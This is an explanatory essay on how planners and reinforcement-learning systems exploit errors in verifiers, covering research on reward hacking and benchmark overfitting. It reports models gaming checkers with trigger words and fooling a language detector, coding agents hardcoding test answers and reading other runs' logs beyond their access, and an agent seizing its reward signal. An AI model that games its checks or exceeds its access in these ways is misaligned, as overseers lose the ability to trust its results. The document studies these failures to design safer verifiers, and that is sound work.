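Planning again at every step didn't help, because nothing that happened to the cart changed the model. At the wall, the planner received the cart's position (8) and speed (zero), but the model still predicted a clear track ahead. Checking each prediction against what actually happened, like the monitor Ammann proposes, helped a lot. The planner marked the position of any failed prediction and stopped using predicted paths beyond it. On the cart, and on a pendulum with an unseen stop, one collision was enough at every setting. The method was less reliable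 on a flat surface with circular obstacles, where the planner still got stuck in 7 of 20 episodes at the greatest distance tested. In the warehouse, the first collision may be the accident the verifier was supposed to prevent.

Language models also wrote programs for the cart, with different results from the chess game. All 20 samples without a collision led to a program that passed the test but left the cart stuck at the wall. When the sample did contain a collision, GPT-5.4 models worked out the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts across the cart and the pendulum. They never worked it out for two-dimensional obstacles, in 156 attempts. The sample they learned from also served as the acceptance test. When Aguilar Martín tested 650 accepted programs on new random runs, 40 failed. If the second test also has 40 runs, a program that omits the wall passes both tests with probability (1 − r)⁸⁰,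 which is 40% for the wall at position 8.

A passed test does rule out some errors. Suppose that neither the true motion nor the model's prediction changes faster than L times the change in position, speed or push. If the two agree to within 0.01 at the tested points, and no point in some region is further than ρ from a tested one, they can differ by at most

0.01 + 2Lρ

anywhere in the region. For 40 random runs, Aguilar Martín proved that, with 95% confidence, ρ is at most 0.363 in a small region around the start. The wall's error is 4.2, so a model with an error that large in this region would need an L above 5.77, compared with 1.27 for the cart's ordinary motion. The proof doesn't apply to the wall itself, where the speed drops to zero at once and no finite L is large enough.

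The planner also searched mostly outside the region where the test gives this kind of guarantee. Only 1.9% of its queries fell inside that region with the faulty model and 2.3% with the correct one, so the error doesn't explain the mismatch. The mismatch arises because random pushes mostly cancel out and leave the cart near the start, whereas a planner looks ahead to distant rewards.

### When the planner doesn't reach the error

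In an early version of the cart experiment, the wall missing from the faulty model did no harm. The planner chose a new random push for every step of its candidate sequences, so its imagined carts also stayed near the start and never reached the distant rewards or the wall. The correct and faulty models therefore ranked all the candidates identically, and the planner behaved the same with either. The error became harmful only after Aguilar Martín made the planner hold each push for several steps and added sequences with a constant push.

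Another search method, which like Tian and colleagues' planner keeps sampling around its best sequences, had a similar effect. With the wall at position 8, about one in 70,000 of its imagined paths crossed the wall, compared with 8% for the original planner, and its returns were the same whether or not the model included the wall. But the method isn't a reliable safety measure, because a search that misses a reward that exists only in the model can also miss a real one. On the pendulum, it earned only about 16 with the correct model, while the original planner earned 20.

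*Dream-MPC* (2026) also reports little sign of exploitation, with a learned model and a planner that adjusts its actions to raise the predicted reward. Predicted and actual returns were close on a task where the planner had to swing up a two-part pendulum. The paper suggests this is because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanning at every step corrected small errors. Replanning didn't help the cart, whose model made the same large mistake at every step.

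### Adding a verifier

Aguilar Martín's planners differ from the planner in a guaranteed safe AI system because they could query the world model freely. The cart's planner compared about 16,000 sequences in an 80-step episode and saw the predicted reward of each. A planner that received only verdicts would learn much less from each query, and neither study measures how many verdicts it would need. All the systems are also small simulations without random disturbances, and Aguilar Martín removed the rule or the wall on purpose. It remains to be seen how often large world models contain omissions that are both this rare and this costly. (Errors that learning systems find during training are a separate body of evidence.)

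The argument that limits the play cost does apply to verdicts. If the planner is run twice with the same random numbers, once with a verifier that uses the correct world model and once with one that uses the faulty model, it submits the same plans, and the robot carries out the same ones, until the two verifiers disagree. The expected extra harm from the faulty model, on a scale from 0 to 1, is therefore at most the probability that the planner submits at least one plan on which they disagree. The patch in aisle twelve causes only false acceptances, so for blind search this probability is within the earlier limit of kε. For a planner that always brakes as late as permitted, it reaches 1 once the planner plans a trip over that crossing.

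## Which verifier errors do learning systems find?

The planners in Aguilar Martín's games never changed, however many answers they got from the faulty world model. A planner can also change with each verdict, so that it comes to propose different plans. Developers train language models this way on a large scale in *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, where the verdicts come from an automatic checker. Studies of this training are the largest body of evidence on what happens when a system repeatedly queries a verifier that has accidental errors.

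### Learning from verdicts

In each round, the model receives a problem, such as a sum or a programming task, and writes several responses. The checker compares each final answer with an answer key, or runs each program on a set of tests. It gives a reward r of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. A common training method then calculates each response's *advantage*,

A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation in the group),

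where the group is all the responses to the same problem. If the checker accepts one response out of four, that response has an advantage of 1.73 and the other three have −0.58. The training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make responses with a positive advantage more likely. If the checker accepts all four responses or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

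Each response is a plan and each check is a query. This learner stores what it has learnt from earlier verdicts in its weights, not in a record of its search, so a habit that led to acceptance on one problem carries over to problems it has never seen. Unlike bisection, it doesn't design queries to settle a question. It can only write responses that it already had some chance of writing, and training makes the accepted ones more common. The verdicts don't show which acceptances are false, so researchers usually identify them with a better checker that isn't used in training.

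Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of such checkers and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate, especially whether the model can learn to trigger it. One audit in their survey found a mathematics checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. In another, an attacker looked for wrong software repairs that would pass the tests, and succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with a single attempt and 28.5% with repeated attempts. The evidence is narrower than the number of studies suggests, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from Alibaba's Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

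### Random errors

A model can learn even when random verifier errors are very common. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics problems and reversed the checker's verdicts on a random 40% of them, so only wrong responses to those problems earned a reward. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test, still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the verdicts were correct. Training failed only when they reversed half the verdicts.

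Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, explain why learning can survive this. Reversing every verdict in a group changes the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

At p = 40%, the training signal is a fifth of its normal strength but still points in the right direction, and at 50% it disappears. Lv and colleagues calculated advantages differently, so a fifth is only a rough estimate for their experiment.

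The reversed verdicts in that experiment might as well have been fixed for each problem instead of redrawn each time. The model could have seen at most 19,200 of the 57,000 problems in the 150 reported training steps, so it probably never saw the same one twice, and nothing in its response could predict a reversal. Plesner and colleagues redrew the noise every time because their model went through the same 374 programming problems repeatedly. Without noise, it passed 89.0% of the tests on new problems. Its average stayed within one point of that when they reversed up to 20% of groups, though the true loss at 20% could be as large as 2.9 points. At 30%, the average fell by two points.

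Noise may also do more harm when it reverses individual responses than when it reverses whole groups. When Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of groups, the model's best score fell from 90.0% to 89.1%, compared with 86.4% when they reversed 10% of individual responses. Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite, but the new comparison includes only two training runs with single-response noise.

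Some models tolerate noise much less well. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of verdicts. Another study found that random errors lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) attributes such differences to how good a model already is at the task. Qwen2.5-7B did reasonably well at mathematics even after training on random rewards, whereas Llama-3.1-8B gained nothing useful from them.

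Lv and colleagues also rewarded Qwen for using 40 stock phrases of mathematical reasoning, without checking its answers. Accuracy peaked at 70.2%, then declined as the responses grew too long to finish. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from abilities the model already had. This makes the 72% harder to interpret, because a good score after noisy training doesn't prove that the model learnt much from the verdicts.

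A simple theory from *Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, covers most of these results. It describes when errors only slow learning and when they reverse it. Let J be the probability that the checker accepts a correct response minus the probability that it accepts a wrong one. As Gupta and Joshi summarise the result, the model learns more slowly if J is positive but below 1, learns nothing if J is zero, and gets worse if J is negative. Reversing 40% of verdicts gives a J of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The theory treats the two acceptance rates as fixed, which is reasonable for errors that the model can't influence.

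### A word the checker always accepts

Egashira and colleagues tested errors that the model can influence. In several experiments, including the one with the word "python", they added a known error to a correct checker. The problems were sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In each of 500 steps, the model wrote four responses to each of 64 new problems, so it received 128,000 verdicts. The smaller of their two main models, from the Qwen family, initially got about 21% of its answers right.

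| Error in the checker | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% |

The model lost about 3 points when the verifier accepted half of all wrong answers at random, but 85 when it accepted one word. Egashira and colleagues found that training can collapse even when false acceptances are very rare at first. They saw the same pattern of outcomes in a model with 32 billion parameters, about twenty times the size of this one.

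The theory based on J doesn't predict this collapse, because J depends on what the model writes. If almost no responses contain "python", the checker is nearly perfect and J is close to 1. If every response contains the word, the checker accepts everything and J is zero. A base error rate measured before training fails to predict the collapse for the same reason.

Removing some false acceptances can make the result worse. When the checker accepted near misses on both sides of the correct answer, the model stopped improving at a moderate level. Egashira and colleagues then accepted near misses on only one side, which halved the range of wrong answers that could pass. Final accuracy was lower, especially for a model from the OLMo family. They suggest that the two-sided error rewards getting close to the correct answer, while the one-sided error steadily pushes the model to overestimate or underestimate.

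### Which triggers do models learn to use?

The words "python" and "Certainly" both guaranteed acceptance, but "Certainly" did much less harm. Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that responses containing a trigger would receive from a correct checker. A positive value means responses with the trigger are better than average. For example, in a group with one correct response out of four, a phrase that appears only in the correct response scores 1.73, and a phrase that appears only in one of the wrong responses scores −0.58.

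They then trained a separate model for each of about 60 three-word phrases, using a checker that accepted any response containing that phrase. These four examples show the main outcomes.

| Phrase | Responses containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
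| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

People naturally write "to the result" when they explain an addition, so the model could use the phrase and still do the sum. But once it used the phrase every time, the checker accepted everything, and the reward no longer favoured better answers. "Reason step by" came from the instructions in the prompt. The model learnt to repeat them instead of answering, and the checker rewarded it.

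The phrase "let me verify" had about the same conditional advantage but was half as common, and it did no harm. Egashira and colleagues attribute this to the rewards that correct answers also earn. If these answers rarely contain the trigger, training on them makes it rarer still, and a trigger that starts out uncommon can disappear before the model comes to depend on it.

Gupta and Joshi describe the loss of accuracy as following the product of a trigger's conditional advantage and its initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues discuss the two factors separately, and their examples suggest that this is safer. The product is about −0.008 for "let me verify", which did no visible harm, and −0.017 for "reason step by", which led to almost total failure. The two phrases with positive products did an intermediate amount of damage. The product may show roughly which triggers matter, but it doesn't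 measure how much damage they do.

Models ignored "python" when it worked only half the time, and conditional advantage doesn't explain this either. Gupta and Joshi say it was too low, but the measure uses correct verdicts, so it doesn't depend on how often the trigger works. A more likely reason is that a wrong answer containing "python" earned half a point on average, while a correct answer always earned a full point. When the trigger worked 80% of the time, training was much slower than normal but did not collapse completely.

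A model must also be able to produce the trigger. Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with a model already trained to follow instructions. It never wrote the word during training, so it learnt as well as it would have with a correct checker. In another experiment, the checker accepted any response within a certain length range. Most models made little use of this, probably because length is hard to control. They exploited it most when the range was around 300, roughly the length their responses reached under a correct checker.

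Models also learn to avoid false rejections. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese. Another kept answering in English but added repeated words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

With a correct checker at every tenth step, models that would otherwise have stopped improving mostly recovered. Preventing the "python" collapse took a correct checker at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept using the trigger alongside correct answers, so they could still have used it if the correct checker had been withdrawn.

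### Language models as checkers

Many tasks have no answer key, so developers often use another language model as the judge. On one set of mathematics problems in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a checker with fixed rules accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of correct ones, while a language-model judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers. Some of these errors are easy to trigger because certain judges accept short responses with almost no content.

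Whether a model finds such an error can depend on luck. In one study in the survey, researchers trained a model ten times against the same judge, changing only the random seed. Five runs collapsed, mostly into responses without content, and these became fixed within about 170 steps. In another study, researchers planted eight biases in a judge. The models never exploited two of them and began exploiting the other six after 68 to 478 steps, starting later on biases that were less related to the task.

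Further training can make a judge more resistant, but only to exploits that someone has found. When researchers trained one judge to reject known exploits, false acceptances fell by more than 90%, and none of the new runs collapsed because of them. A new search then found other exploits that the retrained judge accepted about 9% to 31% of the time.

A checker's accuracy on a fixed sample doesn't show how accurate it will be in training. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) built a checker for AI assistants that operate phone apps. On 450 hand-labelled runs, 99% of those it accepted were correct, compared with 53% for a judge that used only a language model. They offer the checker for use in training, where the assistants would learn from its verdicts and their runs would gradually become less like the 450. Gupta and Joshi found audits of checkers for such assistants but no studies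 of what happens when developers use those checkers in training.

### Errors with no shared trigger

Models do not always learn a verifier's persistent errors. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested this by replacing some of the correct answers in a set of 2,048 training problems with the model's own most common wrong answer. Llama models earned high rewards but did poorly on new problems, which suggests that they had learnt the wrong answers. Qwen models did well on new problems even when nearly all the answers were wrong. However, in a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, wrong answers of this kind lowered average accuracy by 1.5 points when they made up 10% of the answer key and by 9.8 points when they made up all of it.

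These are frozen errors, and a model that meets the same problem repeatedly can exploit them. But a wrong answer that passes on one problem doesn't help with the next. The same was true of the dangerous route that shared a fingerprint with a harmless one.

Chuyifei Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* gives the strongest evidence that a model can train on many such errors without exploiting them further. Zhang used a public collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each. Another project had later added about 105 tests per task, which catch many wrong programs that the original tests accept. Zhang trained a small coding model on 250 tasks, rewarding it either for passing the original tests or for passing the added ones. The two setups were otherwise the same, and Zhang ran each with five random seeds. Zhang also preregistered the main comparison and how large a difference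 would count as harm.

With the original tests, the model earned 8.37 points more reward during training, so it would have looked much better judged by reward alone. On 292 new tasks scored with the extra tests, it was 0.20 points worse. With 95% confidence, the true gap was below 0.75 points, which is under the registered harm threshold of 1.5 points.

The model didn't come to rely on the errors either. Before training, about 15.3% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang found no growth in this share in two other model families, or in a follow-up with twice as much training, although the follow-up could have missed a modest rise in one of them.

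Zhang examined all 2,821 of these programs from the main experiment and confirmed that 48% were wrong, so the original tests had rewarded more than a thousand wrong programs. In the remaining cases, the likely cause of failure was often a faulty extra test or a time limit.

Some of these rewards pushed the model towards wrong programs. In about 12% of the groups in which at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the extra tests, so only false acceptances had a positive advantage. The errors were concentrated in a minority of tasks. On 77 tasks that Zhang had identified as leaky before training, 46% of rewarded programs were false acceptances, compared with 2% on the rest.

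According to Zhang, the model didn't exploit this because the tests let through mistakes it already made, rather than teaching it new ones. Untrained models produced the same characteristic wrong outputs on most of the tasks with persistent errors. The mistakes that pass on different tasks also probably have little in common, so the model had no general habit to learn. Correct programs earned the same reward, so the reward didn't favor the wrong ones. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, one word worked on every problem.

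The result covers short programs and models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Five runs were too few to reliably detect a loss between about 0.2 and 1.5 points. The model trained on the original tests did 1.6 points worse on new tasks whose original tests were leaky, which hints at harm, but in a second model family the equivalent model did 1.4 points better. Larger models might find tricks that work across many tasks, such as a way to make almost any test pass.

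### Reachable, repeatable and rewarded

An accidental error is most likely to become a learnt habit if it is *reachable*, *repeatable* and *rewarded*. It is reachable if the learner sometimes triggers it before it has learnt to do so. A behaviour that appears in one response in a million has about a 12% chance of appearing at all in 128,000 responses, and a single success may change the weights too little to matter. The instruction-trained model never reached "python", so that error had no effect on its training.

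A repeatable error is one that a learning system can exploit reliably and on many different problems. Noise that changes with each query isn't repeatable in this sense. The errors in the leaky tests aren't either, because they don't carry over to other tasks, even though they stay the same on each one.

Training reinforces exploiting a verifier error when doing so gets the learner more reward than its other responses do. In a group of four responses, a falsely accepted one has an advantage of 1.73 if the verifier rejects the other three, but zero if the other three are correct. Training therefore reinforces these errors most strongly on problems that the learner can't yet solve correctly.

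The error at the patch in aisle twelve is repeatable, so whether a learner would exploit it depends largely on the reward. If the reward depends only on acceptance, a route that brakes a metre before the line already gets the full reward, and the learner gains nothing by braking later. If faster routes get more reward, the learner can reach the error in small steps, because braking slightly later increases the reward each time. A model can't learn to produce a word like "python" this way, since half the word gets no reward. The learner could practise braking late at the 199 crossings where it is safe, then do the same in aisle twelve, even if its training had never included a route there.

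## Does the planner have to be looking for errors?

A learner that brakes late because faster routes earn more reward may come to rely on a mistake in the world model without looking for one. To deal with such mistakes, safety engineers estimate how often each component fails and multiply the rates, while security engineers assume that somebody is searching for the failure.

### Failure rates and attackers

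Suppose the robot drives 500 routes a day, all drawn from D, and the base error rate is one in a million. On average, there would be one false acceptance every 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. If each crossing also has a barrier that stops an overrunning robot 999 times in 1,000, an overrun gets past both safeguards about once in 5,500 years, provided the two fail independently.

To a security engineer, the one-in-a-million rate means that an attacker needs about a million attempts, which software can make in a few hours. The failure rates of the verifier and the barrier also may not multiply. An attacker who can test the barrier as freely as they can test the verifier can take one falsely accepted route and keep changing it slightly until the barrier fails too. That takes a few thousand extra attempts, whereas the safety engineer's calculation implies a billion in total.

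Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that AI developers need a security engineer's habits even when nobody is attacking. A cryptographer needs a design that survives every attack anyone can think of, while a bridge builder has to find one design that stands up, and the wind isn't aimed at its weakest joint. Yudkowsky thinks powerful AI is closer to cryptography, because a system that searches a huge number of options for the best one will try options its designers never imagined.

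His central example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the actions leading to the most reward. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, pictured programmers sending it the reward as a signal. One of Hutter's students pointed out that the agent would get even more reward by taking control of the signal. The agent would be doing exactly what it is defined to do, without any malfunction or hostility.

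Yudkowsky concludes that developers should fix even flaws that seem impossible to trigger, such as a space probe's software crashing if seven planets line up. But he doesn't expect people to win a contest against a much more intelligent system, so he thinks the first defence should be a system that isn't searching for harmful options. This is awkward for guaranteed safe AI, which relies on the verifier to stop an untrusted planner's bad plans.

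*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, applies the security view to the "helper" AI systems that many safety proposals use to train or check a main system. FAR.AI knew of no machine-learning system that solves a non-trivial problem and has withstood a well-resourced attack. Its researchers trained an opponent to play the board game Go against the program KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games against a version that plays better than any human. If helpers have similar weaknesses, the systems they check may exploit them.

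FAR.AI estimates this risk from the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper. The ability depends partly on whether the main system knows only roughly how the helper works, can query it, or has a full copy. The incentive is strongest when training rewards the main system for the helper's approval. FAR.AI rates the risk "high" for training on a learned reward and "low-medium" for tools that only audit a finished system, though it calls these ratings subjective. Even an audit comes under some pressure if developers use its results to decide which training runs to continue. A planner in guaranteed safe AI would have query access and a strong incentive, because its plans have no effect until the verifier accepts them.

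The KataGo result is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because the researchers trained their program specifically to beat KataGo. We can infer little from its success about how often ordinary training finds such weaknesses. However, FAR.AI does say that the "adversary" may in practice be a fairly simple training procedure.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, rejects the comparison with security for this kind of procedure. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks on a computer will soon block almost none, because the attackers adapt. A training method that produces a well-behaved system 99% of the time has no such opponent, since the laws that govern training are not, in Pope's phrase, "thinking back". He accepts that an AI system with bad goals would be an adversary, and that some users try to trick chatbots. But a chatbot that users can trick doesn't steer ordinary conversations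 towards its own weak points.

Pope's argument fits the warehouse in one respect. The patch in aisle twelve stays where it is, and nobody lays a smooth coating elsewhere to defeat the engineers when they correct the friction value. Pope's critics agree that training has no hostile intent, but point out that it still searches for whatever scores best. Developers therefore need to work out what would score best before they start. The two sides still disagree about how often an objective that people actually choose will favour something harmful.

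Joar Skalse, who proposed guaranteed safe AI with Dalrymple and colleagues, illustrates the problem with developers who want to be sure that nobody can beat their chess program within a certain number of moves. Human testers can look for quick wins but may miss some. Skalse suggests training a separate model of the rules, which is much easier than learning to play well, and estimating how often the model is wrong. The developers could then prove that the program can't lose that quickly according to the model. He considers this a much stronger guarantee than human testing. But he says the model will probably have some errors and the chess program might be targeting them, so he would also shut the program down if a real game contradicted the model.

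Targeting errors doesn't have to be deliberate. In Aguilar Martín's small chess game, planners reached the missing rule more than ten times as often as random players, only because their games lasted longer.

### Selection without intent

Scott Garrabrant makes the general point in *Optimization Amplifies*. Any optimisation, whether or not it is adversarial, can drastically change small probabilities and errors.

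A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose the planner draws routes from D, and the robot drives only those that the verifier accepts and that also meet some further requirement, such as a deadline. Let s be the share of all routes that qualify. Falsely accepted routes make up a share ε of the total. Even if every one of them meets the requirement, their share of the routes the robot drives is at most

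ε / s.

If ε is one in a million and one route in ten meets the deadline, this limit is one in 100,000. If the robot drives only the fastest one in 1,000 routes, the limit rises to one in 1,000. If it drives only the fastest one in a million, the limit is 1, so the base error rate no longer guarantees anything.

In this calculation, the share of qualifying routes that are falsely accepted depends on how strict the selection is and whether it favours routes on which the model is wrong, not on the planner's intentions. If falsely accepted routes are no more likely than others to qualify, their share stays at ε, however strict the requirement. In aisle twelve, braking late makes a route both fast and unsafe, so selecting for speed pushes the share towards the limit. A planner that searches for errors can exceed the limit, because it doesn't have to draw routes from D.

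We can't tell from the formula how close an ordinary search comes to the limit. The best evidence comes from machine learning, where researchers have spent years selecting systems by their scores on the same test data.

### Benchmarks that survived heavy reuse

A *benchmark* is a shared set of test examples that researchers use to compare systems. They use published scores to decide which ideas to pursue, so each new system depends on earlier scores, much as an adaptive query depends on earlier answers. The coin-flip attack on leaderboards shows how misleading such scores could become.

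In practice, the damage has usually been small. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) summarises two studies from 2019. Benjamin Recht and colleagues made new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by repeating the original procedures. Systems scored noticeably lower on the new images, but most of the improvement from older to newer systems carried over. That improvement would have disappeared if researchers had only been fitting their systems to the old test images. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public leaderboards with final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

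One explanation is that competing systems tend to make the same predictions, so 1,000 submissions amount to far fewer independent attempts. Having many possible answers also makes it harder to gain by guessing. But reuse can still do harm. Bertran and colleagues cite a 2025 reanalysis of automatic searches over training settings, which found that overfitting was common but usually mild. Occasionally it was so bad that the search chose settings that worked worse than the defaults.

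Bertran and colleagues tested another explanation, that successful strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words. Their "explorer" was an AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus. It repeatedly changed a training program, trained a model and received the model's score on a validation set, whose examples it couldn't see. The researchers gave it neutral instructions to try a range of approaches and judge them by their scores. They also scored every improved model on a separate holdout set, but never showed the agent those results. They used eight datasets, for tasks such as predicting incomes from census records, classifying images and modelling language.

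The explorer ran for up to several hundred rounds on each task, and its validation and holdout scores stayed close together. At each of 41 points where it had improved its best score, another agent summarised the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A fresh agent received this summary and the training data, but no validation scores. In 38 cases, its model came within 5% of the explorer's validation score or beat it. On the six tasks where the researchers tried an empty summary, the fresh agent did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries did contain useful information.

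A short summary can't contain much about individual test examples. If there are 100,000 possible tokens, 32 of them hold at most about 530 bits, while the census task has 50,000 yes-or-no validation labels. Bertran and colleagues turn this into a guarantee by applying the union bound to every possible summary. With B tokens from a vocabulary of size V and n validation examples, the fresh agent's validation score differs from its true accuracy by at most

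√(((B + 1) ln V + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

with probability 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, that is about 6 percentage points for the census task and 20 for CIFAR-10, which has only 5,000 validation images. The observed gaps were much smaller. The formula allows for every string of tokens, including nonsense, whereas the real summaries were terse technical recipes. It also covers only the fresh agent's model, not the explorer's. Bertran and colleagues can't completely rule out that Claude had memorised some of the public validation data before the experiment.

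Simple strategies offer less protection against a wrong world model than against overfitting. "Brake as late as the verifier allows" is only seven words long, so it can't be closely fitted to 10,000 stored scenarios, but a robot following it still crosses the line in aisle twelve. In most of these tasks, the researchers randomly split a single pool of examples into validation and holdout sets. A systematic mistake in the pool's labels would have affected both scores equally, so no gap between them would have appeared.

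### Told to win at all costs

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make their agents overfit. They told the agents to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs", said that earlier agents had done very well, and gave them the validation examples with their answers. On several tasks they also made the validation set much smaller, in one case cutting it from 5,000 images to 200, or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result.

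The agents trained on the validation examples, some by mixing them into the training data and others by switching to them entirely in a second phase. Summaries of up to 128 tokens didn't reproduce these gains. The fresh agent fell more than 5% short of the explorer's validation result at all 38 overfitted checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64.

The instructions and the access changed together, so the experiment doesn't show what the aggressive wording would have done on its own. Every exploit the researchers describe required the validation data. An agent with the same instructions but only a score would have needed a slower method, like the coin-flip attack.

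### One set of instructions, two kinds of program

An agent may memorise answers even without such aggressive instructions. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent had to write a program that takes an error-filled speech-recognition transcript of a Quran recitation, identifies the verses recited and divides the transcript by verse. In each experiment, the agent changed the program, ran it on 258 recordings and kept the change if the total error fell. The error is about zero for a perfect program and 2 for one that never answers. Each agent had three runs, each limited to 30 experiments or one hour.

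All six runs independently reached the same general algorithm. Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, when its progress levelled off. It described the remaining failures as unwinnable and added no special rules for individual recordings. Codex continued for 16 to 30 experiments and wrote answers for particular recordings into its programs. One program contained a garbled transcript together with the verse it came from.

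The instructions didn't prohibit this, and the scoring program made it easy. Whenever a program made a mistake, the failure report included the correct verses. The score also came from the same 258 recordings the agents were working on, with no hidden recordings.

In a second study, the researchers divided the recordings into 151 that the agents could use and 107 that they couldn't see. They told both agents about the hidden set, removed the correct answers from the failure reports and isolated each run from the others. After these changes, Codex stopped memorising answers.

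| Average over three runs, unless stated | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First study: error on all recordings | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| First study: verse numbers written into each program | 0 | 19 to 41 |
| Second study: error on visible recordings | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Second study: error on hidden recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| The same, leaving out recordings that aren't recitation | 0.121 | 0.085 |

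In the second study, Codex still reduced the visible error much further than Claude Code did, but this time it used general methods. Its programs were also better at identifying and dividing the hidden recitations, which the researchers hadn't expected. Its total error on hidden recordings was higher only because one of its programs misclassified a recording of something else as a recitation.

The researchers made all their changes at once, so they can't tell which one stopped the memorising. Askarbekuly and colleagues ran each agent three times on one task, so they don't claim to have found a lasting difference between the two products. But the same instructions led to two very different kinds of program.

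### Objectives, instructions and access

The number of queries alone would not have been enough to predict these results well. Codex memorised answers within 30 experiments, while Bertran and colleagues' explorers ran for up to several hundred rounds without noticeable overfitting. The comparison is rough, since 258 recordings are easier to memorise than thousands of images, but what the agents could see and what they were trying to achieve seem to have mattered at least as much as how many queries they made.

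The same applies to the warehouse planner's objective. When the planner draws routes from D, ε / s stays small if it accepts any route that meets a reasonable deadline, but not if it picks the fastest of a million. A planner that designs its own routes could aim for the latest permitted braking point under either objective.

Hidden scores can also help. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrites the code of an AI research agent. Each version of the agent saw only a public score while working on a task. The system used separate results, hidden from that agent, to decide whether to keep the rewrite. In eight days it proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The improvements carried over to four benchmarks not used in the selection.

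The researchers also tested the agents on another task, speeding up small programs for graphics chips. They counted how often an agent improved a program's measured speed without a matching gain when the program ran as part of a larger job. This rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one. The researchers don't know which rewrites caused the drop. One addition was a standing instruction saying that hidden data would decide the score and that the agent should prefer robust methods. An operator could give a planner a similar instruction, but two agents may interpret the same instructions differently, as Codex and Claude Code did.

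Limiting access is harder than it may seem. In early attempts at the second recitation study, a Codex run used a shared version-control database to read the logs of earlier runs and another agent's unfinished program. Claude Code twice saved notes for "future runs" in its long-term memory. Nobody had forbidden either action. Askarbekuly and colleagues discarded the affected runs and gave each new run its own copy of the files, with no history. In the warehouse, a planner that receives only verdicts might still be able to open the engineers' maintenance records and learn about the smooth coating.

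Benchmark results also give only limited reassurance because they are averages. If an agent memorised the answers to five of 5,000 validation images, its score would rise by at most 0.1 percentage points, which would be hard to notice. But if the verifier falsely accepted five of 5,000 routes, the robot could enter an occupied crossing five times. The weighting of mistakes also matters. Codex's single mistake affected one of 107 recordings, but it added 0.5 to that program's error because only two recordings in the hidden set weren't recitation. Safety specifications often give rare failures even more weight.

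One wrong acceptance can also send the rest of the search in the wrong direction. Srikanth and colleagues warn that their scores are noisy, so the system may accept a rewrite that only looks better, and later rewrites then build on it. A planner that keeps varying its fastest accepted route has the same weakness, because false acceptances cluster among similar routes.

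## How can a verifier answer many queries without revealing its errors?

A planner that varies its accepted routes is using what it has learned about the verifier from its verdicts. The operator can make this search less productive by having the verifier reveal less. Statisticians developed methods for this to protect reused holdout sets. In the warehouse, the verifier with 10,000 stored scenarios is most like a holdout set, provided that the planner can't see the scenarios.

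### Listing the planner's queries in advance

Suppose the planner knows nothing about the stored scenarios except the verdicts it has received. Its first route can't depend on them. Its second route can depend on one verdict, so there are at most two possible second routes. After 20 verdicts, there are at most 2²⁰ (about a million) possible transcripts, and so at most that many possible next routes. Someone who knew how the planner works could list all of these routes before the engineers drew the scenarios. Hoeffding's inequality would then apply to each route on the list, and the union bound would cover the whole list. Nobody has to write the list, because the bound depends only on its length. If the planner makes random choices, the argument holds separately for each possible outcome of those choices.

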